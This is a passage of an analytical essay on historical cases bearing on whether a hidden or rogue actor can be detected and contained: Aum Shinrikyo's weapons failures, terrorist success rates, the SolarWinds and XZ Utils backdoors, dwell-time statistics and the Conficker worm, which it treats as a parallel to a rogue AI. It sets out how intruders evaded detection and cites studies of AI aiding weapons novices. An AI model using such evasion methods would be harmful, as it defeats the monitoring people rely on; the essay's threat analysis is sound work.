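Asahara seems to have turned to mass murder after 1990, when the cult spent millions on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Some of the cult's projects were far-fetched, such as researching earthquake machines and buying land in Australia where members hoped to find uranium for a nuclear bomb. Its biological and chemical programs were more serious.

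### Why so few people died

Aum failed in ten attempts to attack a city with biological agents, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a vat of what was supposed to be a deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but he showed no sign of poisoning. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

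Yuki, Hough and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) gives the fullest account of these failures. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, led the study, and his team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Danzig stressed tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a job and can't easily get from reading. When he presented the study, he said the biological work required "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Aum's chief biologist had trained in a different specialty. Danzig thought chemistry depended less on such experience, which may be why Aum's chemical weapons killed people and its biological ones did not.

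The way Aum was run made matters worse. Its leaders managed the weapons programs themselves and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he had little reliable information about what worked. The cult attracted well-educated recruits, but most were young, and it tried and failed to hire experienced weapons engineers from Russia. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, thinks the cult faced so many separate obstacles that overcoming one or two would not have been enough. But he blames Aum's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might have got further.

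On June 27, 1994, Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near a dormitory that housed three judges hearing a land dispute the cult expected to lose. Seven people died soon afterward, and an eighth in 2008. On March 20, 1995, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains converging on Kasumigaseki, the station that serves the main ministries and the national police headquarters. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) reports 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. Older counts list 12 or 13 dead, partly because one victim did not die until 2020.

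Aum had planned something much larger than the subway attack. It had built a plant to produce sarin in what Olson calls nearly battlefield quantities, but an accident in the summer of 1994 shut it down. On January 1, 1995, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported that police had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound. Aum feared a raid and destroyed most of its stock, so its members had to prepare the subway attack in a hurry with poor-quality sarin.

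### Four months between the evidence and the raid

The police had earlier chances to stop Aum. In 1989 a lawyer who represented members' families disappeared with his wife and baby son, and the police did not pursue a follower's tip very far. In the summer of 1993 people living near the cult's Tokyo headquarters made more than 150 complaints in two days about foul smells, which came from a failed anthrax attack. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* recounts that officials asked to inspect the building, the cult refused, and the officials found no obvious danger outside. Police collected samples, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

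After the Matsumoto attack, the local police focused on an innocent resident, but evidence against Aum accumulated. Investigators learned that an affiliate of the cult had bought chemicals that can be used to make sarin, and then heard that fumes had killed plants near the cult's compound in Yamanashi Prefecture. On November 16, 142 days after the attack, a national police laboratory reported traces of sarin in soil from near the compound. The police took another 126 days to raid it.

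Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation at the National Police Agency, explained the second delay in interviews with The Asahi Shimbun and in a book reviewed in *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*. Only three prefectural police forces had jurisdiction. The Tokyo police had the people and equipment for a large raid but no Aum case in their territory. The agency also needed protective clothing from the military and had to consult prosecutors. In November it drew up a plan for 600 investigators. In mid-December its leaders discussed the plan for an hour and decided a search would be premature. By late February they wanted about 3,000 investigators. The Tokyo police joined only after Aum abducted a man in the capital on February 28. On March 19, officials were still arguing about a search they had tentatively set for March 22.

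Aum attacked on March 20. Asahara ordered the attack to prevent the raid, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice, and he may have known the date, since six of his followers belonged to the Tokyo police. The authorities had overwhelming force and knew their opponent, but coordination took four months, and Aum struck first. They had reason to be cautious, because a raid on a nerve agent plant could have killed many officers, and a smaller raid might have provoked the same attack sooner. Kakimi still thinks he should have acted earlier.

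The attack did not save the cult. Police raided it two days later and arrested more than 200 important members within weeks. Japan hanged Asahara and 12 followers in 2018. Aum's successors survived under new names, and one, Aleph, was still gaining more than 100 members a year in 2020, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*.

### How often terrorist groups succeed

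Police also broke up many less famous groups. In RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), Seth Jones and Martin Libicki examined 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. By the end of that period, 268 had ended, 136 had splintered and 244 were still active. Of the 268, 43 percent made peace with their governments, 40 percent were broken up by police or intelligence agencies, 10 percent won, and 7 percent were defeated by military force. So about 27 groups won, or 4 percent of the 648.

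Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. No religious group won. Aum had 10,000 members in Japan, but only a dozen or so carried out its attacks, so in practice it was a small group.

Abrahms (2006) studied the 28 groups, including Aum, that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. They had achieved 3 of their 42 stated aims, or 7 percent. According to the Jerusalem Post, Hezbollah achieved two of the three by driving first international peacekeepers and then Israeli troops out of Lebanon. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of parts of Sri Lanka, which they have since lost. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers achieved none of their aims.

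The result depends heavily on what counts as success. The political scientist Robert Pape found that six of 11 suicide terrorism campaigns between 1980 and 2003 were followed by significant policy changes in the target country. He counted Israel's 1997 release of the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin from prison as a success. Abrahms counted only policy aims, many of them extreme, such as destroying Israel. He rated al-Qaeda's campaign to push American forces out of the Persian Gulf a "limited success", which did not count toward the 7 percent. He also left out intermediate gains such as publicity, although he agreed that terrorism often produces them. Pape's figure is a better measure of whether terrorists can win concessions, while Abrahms's is a better measure of whether they achieve what they are fighting for.

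Abrahms's sample probably makes terrorism look less effective than it is. He used the official list to avoid picking famous victories, but every group on it was still active after 2001. Groups that win outright often stop fighting, so the list probably leaves out some that succeeded.

Neither study shows that terrorism causes failure, because groups might choose terrorism when they are already weak and would probably have lost anyway. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna partly addressed this problem in *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) by comparing rebels in civil wars who used terrorism with rebels who did not. The wars with terrorism lasted longer, but the rebels who used it were less likely to achieve their political aims, so terrorism may help a group survive while making it less likely to win. In *Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?* (2022), Fortna tested the conventional view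 that weaker rebels are more likely to attack civilians indiscriminately, and rejected it. If she is right, weakness alone does not explain why terrorists do so badly.

Like the lists of insurgencies, these lists leave out people whom the police caught before their first attack. A newer list by Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler, which covers 760 groups through 2016, has much the same gap. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2024 that his agency and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage plots since March 2017. Few of those plotters will appear in a dataset of terrorist groups. The true success rate is therefore even lower than RAND's figures.

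However, all these studies measure political success, and a group can do terrible damage without achieving its aims, as al-Qaeda did on September 11. The statistics are therefore much less reassuring about damage than about takeover.

### Whether an attacker needs to succeed only once

In October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Brighton hotel where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying. The bomb killed five people but missed her. The IRA announced that it only had to be lucky once, while she would have to be lucky always.

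Some simple mathematics seems to support the IRA. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an attacker makes a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. An attacker who kept trying would almost always succeed eventually.

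But real attempts are not independent, partly because a group tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose that one group in 100 has a weapon that always works and the other 99 have weapons that never do. A randomly chosen group has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on its first attempt, as before, but still only a 1 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Aum was closer to this case because it probably never had a dangerous biological agent to release. If so, another ninety attempts with the same material would also have failed.

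Failure can also expose the attacker. Police identified the Brighton bomber, Patrick Magee, from a print he had left on a hotel registration card. In 1985 they arrested him together with other IRA members who were planning more bombings. Let q be the chance that a failed attempt leads to the group's capture. The group gets another attempt only if it fails and escapes, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Even if the group would otherwise keep trying forever, its total chance of success is

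p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With p at 1 percent and q at 10 percent, the group's chance of ever succeeding is about 9 percent instead of 63, because it risks being caught each time it tries and gets only about nine attempts on average.

A group that escapes after a failed attack may learn from it and become more dangerous. If the chance of success stays at 1 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in nine attempts is about 9 percent. If it rises by one percentage point after each failure, the total is about 37 percent. Aum kept trying for years, and Bleek thinks the lack of consequences emboldened it. He recommends responding firmly to failed attacks and lesser crimes, because worse ones may follow.

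The original formula works better for many separate groups than for one persistent group. In a study published by the think tank CNAS (2011), Danzig and his co-authors compared the threat from extremist cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded. Arresting one cult does not stop the next, and a second cult will not necessarily repeat the first one's mistakes. If a hundred unconnected groups each have a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent.

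### Lack of skill, fear of capture, and AI

Aum's biological attacks failed mostly for lack of skill. The police did not know the attacks had happened, so they were not looking for the people responsible. At other times, though, fear of the police held the cult back. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum concluded that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. It did not restart the biological program until 1992. In January 1995 it destroyed its sarin because of a newspaper article. According to Global Security Newswire, Danzig's study called the police pursuit "remarkably lax" but found that occasional police actions had forced Aum to shelve its programs several times.

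The two causes are hard to separate completely. Fear of being traced kept Aum away from legitimate suppliers, and secrecy confined the work to a small circle of people who often lacked the necessary skills. According to Olson, one of them stopped another attack shortly before the subway attack by leaving the toxin out of the devices, possibly for reasons of conscience.

AI could supply some of the skill that Aum lacked. In two 2026 studies, it helped novices much more at a computer than in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without them on biology problems relevant to security. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work. About 5 percent of those with AI completed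 the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so the benefit could be large or nonexistent.

The laboratory trial suggests that tacit knowledge was still a barrier in mid-2025. But AI has improved greatly since then, so the trial probably understates how much help a novice could get now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to build such weapons.

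A group with better advice can still get caught. It has to find premises, buy equipment and trust its members, and a company that hosts an AI model may notice what the group asks the model. The group can avoid that last risk by running a downloaded model on its own computers.

Suppose AI raised a group's chance of success per attempt from 1 percent to 5 percent. If the police still had a 10 percent chance of catching the group after each failure, its total chance of success would rise from about 9 percent to about 34 percent. To bring that back down to roughly 10 percent, the police would need a 50 percent chance of catching the group after each failure. They can do this only if they recognize failed attacks. In 1993, the Tokyo police had samples from a failed attack but did not test them.

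## The SolarWinds intrusion and the delay before discovery

Computer intrusions can escape notice even when they succeed, unlike Aum's biological attacks, which escaped notice because they failed. Copying a file leaves the original in place. In 2019 and 2020, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into an American software company, SolarWinds, and used its product to spy on government agencies and businesses. An intelligence service is a far stronger opponent than a cult, but this one was up against the US government and much of the American technology industry, and almost two years passed before anyone worked out what it was doing.

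### A tampered software update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organizations use to monitor their own networks. Orion can see much of a network, so it is very useful for a spy to control. The intruders were inside SolarWinds as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The company never established exactly how they got in. They spent at least nine months stealing passwords and studying how the company made its software. In October 2019 they inserted harmless code into Orion to check that it would reach the finished product, and it did.

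Programmers write source code, and an automated build system turns it into the program that customers install. The intruders planted a tool in SolarWinds' build system that added their own code at the last step. The source code itself was unchanged, so a reviewer reading it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then digitally signed the result, certifying to customers that the update was genuine. It released updates containing the malicious code, later named Sunburst, between March and June 2020.

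SolarWinds told regulators on December 14, 2020, that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed a tampered version (*Form 8-K*, 2020). SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the intruders went on to hack fewer than 100 of these customers through Sunburst. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as victims, including some that the intruders had entered by other means, such as trying common or stolen passwords on many accounts.

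This restraint helped keep the operation secret. Unlike the IRA, which boasted that it only had to be lucky once, a spy has to go undetected by every victim, so each additional victim makes discovery more likely.

Kevin Mandia, the chief executive of the security firm FireEye, described the intruders' methods at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). Sunburst stayed inactive for 11 days after installation so that nobody would connect its first signals with the update. It looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down, and it disguised its messages as ordinary Orion traffic. In networks they cared about, the intruders stole passwords and digital keys and logged in as employees. These logins did not stand out because most employees were logging in from home during the pandemic.

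### How FireEye found it

FireEye, which investigated more than 1,000 break-ins in 2020, was also a victim of the SolarWinds intrusion. In November its staff saw that someone had registered a new phone to an employee's account. They asked the employee, who knew nothing about it.

FireEye assigned almost 100 people to the investigation. They followed every lead and still did not know how the intruder had entered. The earliest trace was on an Orion server, so they examined the Orion update, which contained 18,000 files and, once they had translated the programs back into low-level instructions, more than a million lines of code. They found the implant in December. Mandia told the senators that the update was the last place anyone would look, and that his team got there only after thousands of hours of ruling out everything else.

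FireEye announced the breach even though its lawyers advised that it had no legal duty to do so. The majority then moved quickly. On December 13 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, ordered federal agencies to act, and three days later the White House activated a group to coordinate the response, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. FireEye, Microsoft and GoDaddy took over the internet address that Sunburst contacted for instructions and turned it into an off switch for the malware.

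Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, wondered whether the intrusion would still be unknown if FireEye had kept quiet. Mandia thought the government would have uncovered it eventually. He said that none of the officials he told about his team's findings seemed surprised, because they had already sensed that something was wrong on certain networks.

At least four organizations, including FireEye itself, had seen signs of the intrusion months before FireEye discovered it. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2023 that in May 2020 the Justice Department noticed one of its Orion servers contacting an unfamiliar address. The department called in Mandiant, FireEye's investigations unit, and SolarWinds' engineers searched their code for a flaw but found none. The inquiry tapered off that summer. Two other security firms, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks, also traced suspicious activity to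 Orion servers in 2020 without finding the cause.

### Why larger budgets did not help

The US government was spending roughly $17 billion a year on cybersecurity. Nearly every civilian agency used EINSTEIN, a system that compares network traffic with the signatures of known attacks. Nobody had a signature for the Sunburst malware, so EINSTEIN did not catch it. After the discovery, CISA loaded its signatures and EINSTEIN helped find more victims, according to Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack*. Spending more on the same kind of system would have made little difference, because such a system can recognize only attacks that someone has already found.

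The intruders also relied on channels that defenders trusted. Sunburst reached the customers who followed the standard security advice to install updates promptly. Atlantic Council's *Broken Trust Report Summary* (2021) counts at least seven similar major attacks in the previous decade. Yet GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2021) recounts that none of the 23 federal agencies GAO reviewed in 2020 had fully adopted the recommended precautions against compromised suppliers.

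American law also helped the intruders, because they ran much of the operation from rented servers inside the United States, where the National Security Agency may not monitor private networks. They used different internet addresses for each victim, so a victim who shared a suspicious address would not have helped the others much.

Nobody was responsible for putting together the information about the attacks. Microsoft could see that several agencies were under attack, but its contracts barred it from telling one part of the government about an attack on another, so it had to ask each agency to pass on the news. Private victims often had no duty to tell the government anything. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that only the attacker knew everything that had happened.

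Some agencies could not reconstruct even their own part of the intrusion. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) quotes GAO's finding that some agencies kept records of network activity for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. An agency that kept them for 90 days could not check in December what Orion had done in the spring. SC Media reports that 19 agencies did not classify the intrusion as a "major incident" and that most of them gave no further explanation.

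A rough calculation shows how much a shared count might have helped. Suppose that 5 percent of Orion's 18,000 customers see their server contact a strange address for innocent reasons, and that all 100 real victims see it too. About 995 customers then have the same clue, and it is a false alarm for nine out of ten of them, so each is right to treat it as minor. But someone who counted all the reports and knew the usual number, about 900, could see that 995 was unusually high. If the innocent cases are independent, chance alone would produce 995 or more less than once in a thousand tries. In practice they might not be independent, because a harmless change to Orion could cause hundreds of false alarms at once. Someone would also have to guess in advance that this was the clue to count.

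Senator Ron Wyden thought the discussion made the intruders sound too formidable. Orion does not need the internet to work, and Sunburst was nearly harmless until it could contact its controllers. The Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, and Wyden asked why other agencies had not done the same or used a firewall to block the traffic. Mandia answered that his company stages more than 600 practice break-ins a year and that a firewall had never stopped one. Wyden seems right about Sunburst, since SolarWinds later confirmed that the code could not reach its controllers from an offline server. But Mandia had a point about the group, because it had ways in besides Sunburst.

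### How long intruders stay hidden

Security firms measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before being discovered. Counting from January 2019, the dwell time at SolarWinds was about 700 days.

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant's annual report, *M-Trends*, which is based on the company's own investigations. In an early edition covering cases from 2011, the median dwell time was 416 days, and 94 percent of victims learned of the intrusion from someone outside their organization. The median fell to 146 days by 2015 (Bruneau, *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report*, 2016), to 24 days by 2020 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops*), and to a low of 10 days in 2023 (Vumetric, *Global attacker median dwell time continues to fall*, 2024).

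It has since risen, to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). In 2025, 52 percent of victims found the intrusion themselves. Another 34 percent heard about it from an outside party such as the police or a security firm, and 14 percent heard from the attackers, usually in a ransom demand.

These figures almost certainly make defenders look better than they are, because they leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. Suppose 100 intrusions take place and defenders eventually discover 60, half of them within 14 days. The published median is 14 days, but defenders have found only 30 of the 100 intrusions by then. The true median is the time it takes to find the fiftieth, which could be many months. If defenders instead discovered fewer than 50, the median intruder would stay hidden indefinitely.

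The median dwell time also depends on the mix of crimes. Extortionists reveal themselves when they demand a ransom, and CISO MAG reports that Mandiant attributed part of the earlier fall in dwell time to a surge in ransomware. If investigators handled 100 intrusions by spies that each lasted 122 days, the median would be 122 days. Adding 101 intrusions by extortionists who each sent a ransom note after five days would lower it to five, even if nobody had become better at catching spies. The actual median for espionage in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 122 days. Intrusions involving Brickstorm, a program that gives spies hidden access to equipment many security tools cannot monitor, lasted 393 days on average.

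Missing records can make the measured lag too short, because investigators who date an intrusion from the earliest evidence they find may date its start too late. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns that organizations which keep records for the standard 90 days cannot see how such a long intrusion began. But better detection can raise the median lag, because a defender who discovers a spy who broke in two years ago adds a very long case to the data.

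Some of the improvement since 2011 is real. The share of victims who found the intruder themselves rose from 6 percent to 52 percent, and ransom notes cannot explain that. But a median of two weeks before discovery, though shorter than in the past, is too long against an attacker who can do the damage in an afternoon. Criminals who break into networks often hand them over to a second gang, and Kutscher reports that the median time from break-in to handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

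### The XZ Utils backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing the speed of database software when he noticed that remote logins to his machine were using a surprising amount of processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a free data-compression program that is part of nearly every version of the Linux operating system. Someone had hidden a backdoor in it that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in.

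The person or group responsible used the name Jia Tan and had begun contributing to XZ Utils in late 2021. One unpaid volunteer maintained the project. In 2022 several accounts, possibly fake, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan did useful work, gradually became a trusted maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with the backdoor, most of it hidden in files that looked like test data. As at SolarWinds, the malicious code entered when the program was built, so people who read the ordinary source code would probably have missed it.

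Freund published his findings on March 29, about five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that companies run on their servers. If it had gone unnoticed for a few more months, it might have spread to a huge number of machines. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

Open-source advocates can fairly call this a success, because Freund could examine the code himself and warn everyone within days. But he was not looking for an intruder, and he said the discovery had required a lot of coincidences. A backdoor without the half-second delay might have gone unnoticed. Nobody can say how many similar backdoors exist, because undiscovered ones go uncounted, which is also why dwell-time figures are too low. One attempt that failed because of a lucky discovery is weak evidence that such attempts usually fail.

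### Whether attackers really have the advantage

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, disputes the common belief that computer attacks are cheap and defense is hopeless. She defines the offense-defense balance as a comparison of the attacker's benefits minus costs with the defender's benefits minus costs. She argues that skilled labor makes up most of the cost on both sides, that the balance depends on the attacker's goal, and that it makes sense only for a particular operation between particular opponents.

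Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. She attributes it to the United States and Israel. The attackers had to learn how the plant's engineers ran the machines, and much of that knowledge was tacit, like the laboratory skill that Aum lacked. She estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months.

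The SolarWinds intrusion partly supports her argument. Microsoft estimated that at least 1,000 skilled engineers worked on the operation. Microsoft was a victim and may have preferred a formidable opponent, but the long preparation alone suggests that the operation was expensive. If the engineers cost $100,000 each and worked for a year, the total was $100 million. That is only about 0.6 percent of what the US government was spending on cybersecurity, though the government had to defend against every other attacker with the same money.

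Slayton concedes that breaking into information systems is fairly cheap, while causing precise physical effects is expensive. SolarWinds was an information breach, the kind of operation in which she expects attackers to do well. She also describes a race between attackers looking for flaws to exploit and defenders looking for flaws to fix, and thinks well-managed organizations can do much better in it than they usually do. Defenders appear to have been losing that race in 2025. According to Kutscher's account of Mandiant's figures for that year, attackers exploited flaws an estimated seven days, on average, before a fix was available.

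*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars lean toward thinking offense has the advantage but have not reached a consensus. Slayton's argument also depends on skilled labor staying scarce, which may change now that AI systems can attack test networks.

The other reason for optimism is that the intruders achieved little in the end. They did some damage by stealing secrets, but they came nowhere near a takeover of the US government, and their victims were able to investigate and rebuild.

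Much of this was the intruders' choice, though. Mandia told the senators that disrupting the networks would have been easier than the careful theft his team observed. In 2017 a different Russian agency tampered with an update to Ukrainian accounting software and released NotPetya, destructive code that could spread by itself. Smith said it damaged about 10 percent of Ukraine's computers. George Kurtz, head of the security firm CrowdStrike, pointed out that an intruder who starts breaking things is likely to get caught. That risk deters a spy who wants to keep reading, but it would not deter an attacker who only needs to do damage once.

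Removing the intruders was also slow. CISA warned that it would be "highly complex and challenging", and was still helping agencies do it in June 2021, six months after the discovery. GAO concluded in 2022 that the intruders might still have undetected access. Mandia had predicted that they would return even if they were removed. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the same group had been reading the email of some of its senior leaders, after guessing the password to an old test account. The group was searching, among other things, for what Microsoft knew about it.

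## The Conficker worm and the coalition that fought it

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, which makes it one of the closest historical parallels to a rogue AI spreading across the world's computers. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers. Researchers noticed it within hours, whereas the SolarWinds intruders, who picked their victims carefully, stayed hidden for almost two years. Conficker's opponents included Microsoft and most of the antivirus industry, but they had no organization for fighting it together and had to build one in a few weeks.

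### How the worm spread and took orders

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released an urgent fix for a flaw in Windows. Four weeks later, someone released Conficker, a worm that attacked computers without the fix. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 of the worm's opponents, describes its first night as recorded on a network that the research institute SRI International used to watch for attacks. On November 20, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing that network, barely more than usual. By nine the next morning, the rate was 115,000 an hour.

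A second version, released in late December, also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. The worm infected computers in the British, French and German militaries. A security firm estimated in January 2009 that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the fix. Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected, because researchers counted internet addresses, and one computer can use several addresses while several computers can share one. Most estimates were above five million, and the highest was 15 million.

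Every day, the worm calculated a new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions, because defenders could easily have blocked a single fixed address. The worm's authors could calculate the same list in advance, and they needed to register only one name to reach the infected machines. Researchers soon worked out the formula too. But the worm accepted only instructions with its authors' digital signature, so a defender who owned one of the names could not order the machines to delete the worm. To block the authors' instructions, defenders had to claim every name on each day's list for as long as the machines stayed infected.

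### Rivals who claimed the addresses first

The security firm FireEye had tried this method in late 2008 against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam. It kept Srizbi's operators out for about two weeks, but then it ran short of money and they took their network back.

To fight Conficker, a small company called Support Intelligence began registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts what followed from the viewpoint of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system. In late January 2009, Support Intelligence asked ICANN for help with the fees. Several larger firms had started to contribute, but Neustar, which ran the .biz registry, saw that the arrangement was "fundamentally unsustainable" and placed too much of the burden on one person.

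Many of the people needed to fight the worm happened to be at a conference in Atlanta on February 3. The companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block the worm's domain names, and ICANN agreed to waive its fees. The Chinese registry joined soon after. On February 12 Microsoft announced the coalition, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's creators. The group had already claimed all the worm's domain names for the next ten days. Its 30 listed members included competing antivirus companies, such as Symantec, McAfee and Kaspersky, and the Georgia Institute of Technology, which stored the data because the rival companies regarded it as neutral.

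The worm's creators responded within weeks. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), researchers discovered a new version on March 4 that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1. The names used 110 different endings, most of them national ones, such as China's .cn. The coalition, which had struggled to coordinate eight endings, had less than a month to persuade more than 100 registries to cooperate.

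The change also made the job harder for the worm's authors. Each infected machine would try only 500 of the 50,000 names, so one registered name would reach about 1 percent of machines a day. But if a single registry refused to help, about 450 names a day would remain available to register. If the authors registered 50 of those, a given machine would have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.99^50) of finding at least one. The defenders therefore needed nearly every registry to cooperate, because the authors could exploit a single weak one if they had the money for 50 names.

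ICANN had never tried to contact all the national registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. Some registries wanted a court order first, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Nearly all the registries cooperated in the end. Nothing happened on April 1, despite weeks of alarming news coverage.

A week later the worm's creators reached infected machines anyway, but only those that already had the new version. That version let infected computers pass files directly to one another, so the creators did not need a domain name. They used it to install a program that sent spam and another that scared people into buying fake antivirus software.

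### Why members of a group may not pay for their own defense

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to provide things that all their members want. Suppose a defense costs 10 and produces benefits worth 100, which 50 members share equally whether or not they helped pay. Each member receives 2, so a member that pays the whole cost alone loses 8, even though the group gains 90.

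If all 50 split the cost, each would pay 0.2 and come out 1.8 ahead. But a member that expects the others to pay does better by keeping its 0.2, so nobody may pay for the defense even if everyone agrees that it is worth ten times its cost. Making the members richer does not change this, because each would still lose 8 by paying for the defense alone. This is a serious problem for the view that a majority with 99 percent of the resources will use them.

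Mancur Olson expected small groups to do better than large ones at providing shared benefits. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 to the whole group and costs 10 to provide. With fewer than ten equal members, each one's share is more than 10, so any of them would gain by paying the full cost. A large group can also succeed if one member has an unusually big stake. In a group of 50, a member that receives 15 of the 100 gains 5 by paying the full cost, even if the other 49 contribute nothing. Microsoft was probably in this position, since the infected computers belonged to its customers and its reputation was at risk.

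Lower costs help too. If the cost falls from 10 to 1, each of the 50 members gains from paying even if no one else does. ICANN lowered costs by waiving its fees. Some members also received private rewards, such as publicity, professional contacts and data about infected machines that they could use to sell cleanup services.

The theory fits FireEye and Support Intelligence well, because each took on the cost for everybody and could not keep it up. It fits the volunteers less well, because many had full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and on weekends. They told the Rendon Group that they mainly wanted to stop a dangerous threat. Their unpaid hours support that account, though people tend to describe their own motives favorably. Most of the core members also knew one another from earlier efforts, and the group was small enough for them to notice who did the work.

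### What coordination cost

Relying on volunteers contributed to lapses on March 10 and 17, when the group failed to register domain names that it should have claimed. The worm's creators used the gaps to upgrade some of their machines to the new version. The group had missed two or three names out of more than 8,000, having claimed at least 250 a day for more than a month. Interviewees blamed human error and a lack of time to check the lists. Some thought that two or three paid staff might have prevented the mistakes. Nobody hired such staff, although Microsoft, IBM and Cisco were all members and could easily have paid them.

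The group also became hard to manage. By late March its email list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. The group had split into smaller teams in mid-March. Nearly everyone thought this was right, but the teams did not always tell one another what they were doing. Members quarreled over who could talk to reporters and who would get credit. Like the countries that restricted what their troops could do in Afghanistan, members could refuse any task. "We couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do," one said, because they would quit.

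Other criminals benefited while the group was busy. One interviewee thought that Zeus, a program for stealing banking passwords, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker." Another said there was no chance the same people could have handled two such threats at once. Several described burnout. Nobody started one six-month technical job because they assumed the group would not last that long.

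Governments contributed little. The US government funded SRI's analysis of the worm, and an FBI agent attended the Atlanta meeting, but the government's computer emergency team did not join the email list until mid-March, almost four months after the worm appeared. One member was too harsh in describing the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge." Members also complained that officials took information and gave none back, and that some presented the group's research in classified briefings without credit.

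The members disagreed about whether they wanted more help from governments. Some thought fighting such threats was plainly a government's job, while others feared that American leadership would politicize the effort and put off other countries. Once China agreed to help, it quickly blocked all the .cn domain names the worm might contact, apparently including some that already had owners, without first checking who the owners were. Most governments could not have done this without protests.

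### The authors lost control, but the machines stayed infected

The group succeeded at its main task. After March 2009 the worm's creators never regained control of the millions of machines that still had the earlier versions. The new version had reached about a million machines, but that number fell to between 300,000 and 400,000 by December. This counts as containment of a rogue actor, because the worm survived but did not cause the disaster many people feared.

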